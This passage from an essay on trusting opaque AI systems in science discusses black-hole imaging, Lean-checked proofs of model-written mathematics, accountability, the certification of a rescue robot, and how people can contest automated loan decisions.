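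This concern is practical because developers train some machine learning methods for black holes on simulations of hot plasma falling inwards. For the black hole in our galaxy, the astronomers compared such simulations with 11 facts from observation. No simulation matched all 11. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. Doboszewski and Elder argue that these simulations are themselves opaque, because scientists can't confidently say which features make them succeed or fail. Two networks trained on them could therefore agree because they share a mistake. The existing imaging programs don't use the simulations, so they can provide a better check.

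Checking images with the slower programs also takes time, and the astronomers want machine learning because they collect data faster than they can analyse them. An image based on data from 2018 came out only in 2024, and a planned extension would increase observing time from about a week a year to about three months. If the slower programs had to check every image, a faster method would save little time. The astronomers will probably have to check a sample and rely on the method's record for the rest, which raises the same questions about records that independent checks were supposed to avoid.

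### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics. OpenAI says that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

An author using Lean writes every definition, statement and step in a formal language. A fairly small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The rules are the same whether the author is a person or a model, so someone who accepts a checked proof doesn't need to know anything about the model. She relies on the kernel, and if the proof is very long she can't go through all the steps herself. But experts can read the kernel's code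 and run the same proof through checkers written by other people. The first premise of the sceptical argument would still rule out her belief, which seems a good reason to reject that premise.

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they think it does. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd, or equal to 2", the formal statement would have an easy proof, because every even number n above 2 is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. The kernel would accept this proof, but the actual conjecture would remain unproved. This mistake is easy to spot, but a theorem in modern geometry may depend on hundreds of definitions, and an error in any of them could change its meaning.

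People also have to check which axioms a proof assumes, since anything follows from contradictory axioms. And they have to decide whether the theorem is new or interesting. A proof with 100,000 formal steps may give them excellent reason to believe the theorem without helping them understand why it is true.

Mathematicians can check a manuscript that has no formal proof by reading it, but this takes time. If two referees each need a week for a manuscript, 100 manuscripts will take 200 weeks of work, or nearly four years for one person. Until someone has read a manuscript, nobody can believe its result on the strength of its argument. The success of the checked proofs is also a poor guide to whether the unchecked results are correct. Suppose a model writes 1,000 manuscripts, of which 800 are correct, and its developers formalise 600 of the correct ones and none of the incorrect ones. Everyone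 can then see 600 correct results and no known mistakes, but only half of the remaining 400 are correct.

A proof is easier to check than a black hole image because the whole argument for the theorem is on the page. Astronomers can't tell from an image alone whether it is accurate. They can compare it with images made by other programs, but those programs all use data from the same telescopes, so the images could share the same errors.

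### Nobody to answer for the missing steps

In all of these cases, most people rely on checks that somebody else has made. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that research depends on trust between scientists, because no member of a large team can vouch for the whole result. Koskinen (2023) calls this the necessary trust view in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Trust here is more than reliance, as in Baier's distinction. A scientist who can't check a colleague's work counts on her to be honest and careful, and can hold her responsible if she isn't. A biologist can't hold her microscope responsible, but she can trust its designers, who understand how it works.

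Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails for essentially opaque instruments, which she thinks many AI systems are. No accountable person fully understands how such an instrument works, so nobody can take full responsibility for it. The instrument may also have value judgments built into it, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more tumour. Scientists normally trust their colleagues to make such judgments acceptably, but in a trained network there may be no one who made them knowingly.

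Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as a single agent. After all, we trust people even though they can't follow everything that happens in their own minds. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow for such combined agents, but only if the person can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but could miss a less obvious mistake. She adds that scientists don't accept a claim just because a colleague's mind produced it. The colleague has to give reasons that others can examine, and there may be none for an opaque system's output.

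The knot theorem and proofs checked in Lean meet this demand for public reasons. The X-ray network's scores and AlphaFold's untested predictions are harder cases. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. In 2020 its developers entered it in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories hadn't yet published, so nobody could fit the predictions to the answers. Ortmann argues that scientists who rely on an opaque system need convincing evidence, gathered by researchers who deserve trust, that the system is reliable in the context where they use it, but that nobody has to understand everything the network learned in training.

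Ortmann seems right about what scientists need in order to believe an output. His reply also allows a role for trust, since testers can be careless or dishonest, and their colleagues can blame them for it. But testers can be held responsible only for what they tested. If the X-ray network fails on patients with a rare curvature of the spine, and nobody had reason to include such patients in the tests, the doctors have received bad advice even though the testers did nothing wrong.

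Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, holds that developers can be epistemically responsible for what an opaque system does, and points out that some uncertainty remains even in science done entirely by people. We hold people responsible for things they don't fully understand. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite she couldn't have predicted. But paying for harm afterwards is different from vouching for something beforehand, and scientists who use a colleague's results need the colleague to vouch for them. An owner who has watched her dog with children for years can vouch for it to some extent from its past behavior, which is the kind of assurance Ortmann has in mind.

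Responsibility of this kind can also be partial. Ratti says scientists have more control over a method when it better meets their field's standards and when one or more of them can better trace, in terms the field accepts, how it reached its result. The polymerase chain reaction, a routine way of copying DNA, meets biologists' standards, and they can trace how it produces its results. Someone who has tested the X-ray network against biopsies can answer for how well it meets medical standards on patients like those in the test, but can say little about how it reached a particular score.

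### "Door, 100%"

Even if testers know exactly how often a system is right, someone still has to read its output and form a belief. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) think that Durán and Formanek pay too little attention to this person. In their example, a police officer might steer a rescue robot from the KIARA research project through a suspected bomb laboratory. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software, and the officer can't check their work.

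Suppose the robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door. Someone who knows the system will be more cautious, because the percentage is a score that the software calculates, and it can be 100 per cent even when the label is wrong. Schmidt and Blatt infer that reliability belongs to the whole process that produces a belief, including both the person and the machine.

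Suppose the software labels 1,000 objects as doors, and 950 of them are doors. A novice who accepts every label will be right 95 per cent of the time. An experienced operator knows that the software often mislabels tall cabinets as doors, so she suspends judgment on 60 objects, including 40 of the 50 mistakes. She accepts the other 940 labels, and 930 of them are correct, which is about 99 per cent. The software is the same in both cases, so testing it alone wouldn't show how reliable either person's beliefs are.

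The robot's radiation map can mislead people more seriously. The current version detects radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the source may not be solid. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays, and the map doesn't show this. An officer who doesn't know about these limits could believe a room is safe when it isn't, even if the map has worked as designed.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process must be right more often to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. A simple calculation shows why this is sensible as a rule for action. Let p be the chance that the map is right about a room being safe, b the benefit of going in if it is right, and h the harm if it is wrong. Going in is worthwhile only if p·b is greater than (1 − p)·h, which means that

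p > h / (h + b).

p has to be above 99 per cent if the harm would be 99 times as great as the benefit, and above 99.99 per cent if it would be 9,999 times as great.

It is less clear that the stakes change what someone is justified in believing. Philosophers call the view that they do "pragmatic encroachment", and Schmidt and Blatt note that it is controversial. It implies that a trainee watching a recording of the screen could be justified in believing the room is safe while the officer at the door, with the same evidence, is not. Those who find this odd can say, as with the police face-matching program, that the stakes affect only the decision, so the officer needs more evidence before going in.

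An officer usually can't gather that evidence herself. Schmidt and Blatt think that most users, and most people affected by a system, have to depend on certifiers, which are institutions that assess systems by recognised standards. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, in which the developers list the system's main parts, how they work together, which problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Certifiers therefore need some knowledge of the inside of the system, though far less than a survey of every step would give them. They also have to assess how the system works with its users, and whether the users' training covers its limits.

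On this account, the justification is spread over several people. The developers know how they built the robot, the certifiers know how well it works with trained officers, and the officer has good reason to believe the certifiers. She is better placed than BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, who had no evidence that his power was reliable. But her justification depends on the quality of the certification. In 2017 the US aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees. Software that could push the plane's nose down, which the pilots' manuals didn't describe, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Schmidt and Blatt say that certifiers need constant scrutiny from experts and a public that is free to criticise them. That makes failures easier to expose, though perhaps not before the first accident.

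### What a rejected applicant is owed

Suppose a bank uses a certified model that decides correctly for 99 per cent of loan applicants. Out of 100,000 applicants, it will wrongly reject or accept about 1,000. The bank may be justified in believing that each decision is correct, but someone who has been wrongly rejected can't use the model's record to show that her case is one of the errors.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, therefore separate justification from contestability. Justification, in their sense, concerns whether using a model at all is defensible, given its reliability and fairness for everyone it affects. Developers and the institutions that use the model have to show this, mostly through experts. A decision is contestable if the person it affects gets enough information to demand that the institution revoke it. She has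 to find the error herself, so the information must make sense to a non-expert. They also distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice about how to get a better decision next time.

A model can be reliable even if nobody can contest its decisions, and giving people information they can use to object doesn't make an unreliable model's outputs more believable. This distinction also helps with the case of Kathryn, whom the NarxCare program flagged for drug misuse because of drugs that vets had prescribed for her pets. She needed to know which prescriptions the program had counted, and statistics about its accuracy would not have helped her.

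Counterfactual explanations, a popular way to inform people about a decision, describe a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, and finding them doesn't require looking inside the model. They often help with recourse, since the applicant now knows what to aim for.

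Huang and Grote are less optimistic about their use for contesting a decision, especially when the fault lies in the data or the computation. Suppose the applicant earns $40,000 but the bank has recorded $30,000. If the bank tells her that an income of $35,000 would have been enough, she will notice the mistake. But suppose the bank has recorded her income correctly and wrongly recorded a missed payment. The explanation about income may still be true of the model, since a higher income would have made up for the missed payment. She learns nothing about the error and may spend a year trying to earn more.

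They propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number of times. The applicant could enter her true details, with no missed payments. If the model approved the loan, she would know that the bank had used different details, and she could demand to see them. This wouldn't help her if the bank's data were correct and the model treated people like her unfairly. The model would reject her again, and to show that the rejection was unfair she would probably need to know how it had treated other applicants.
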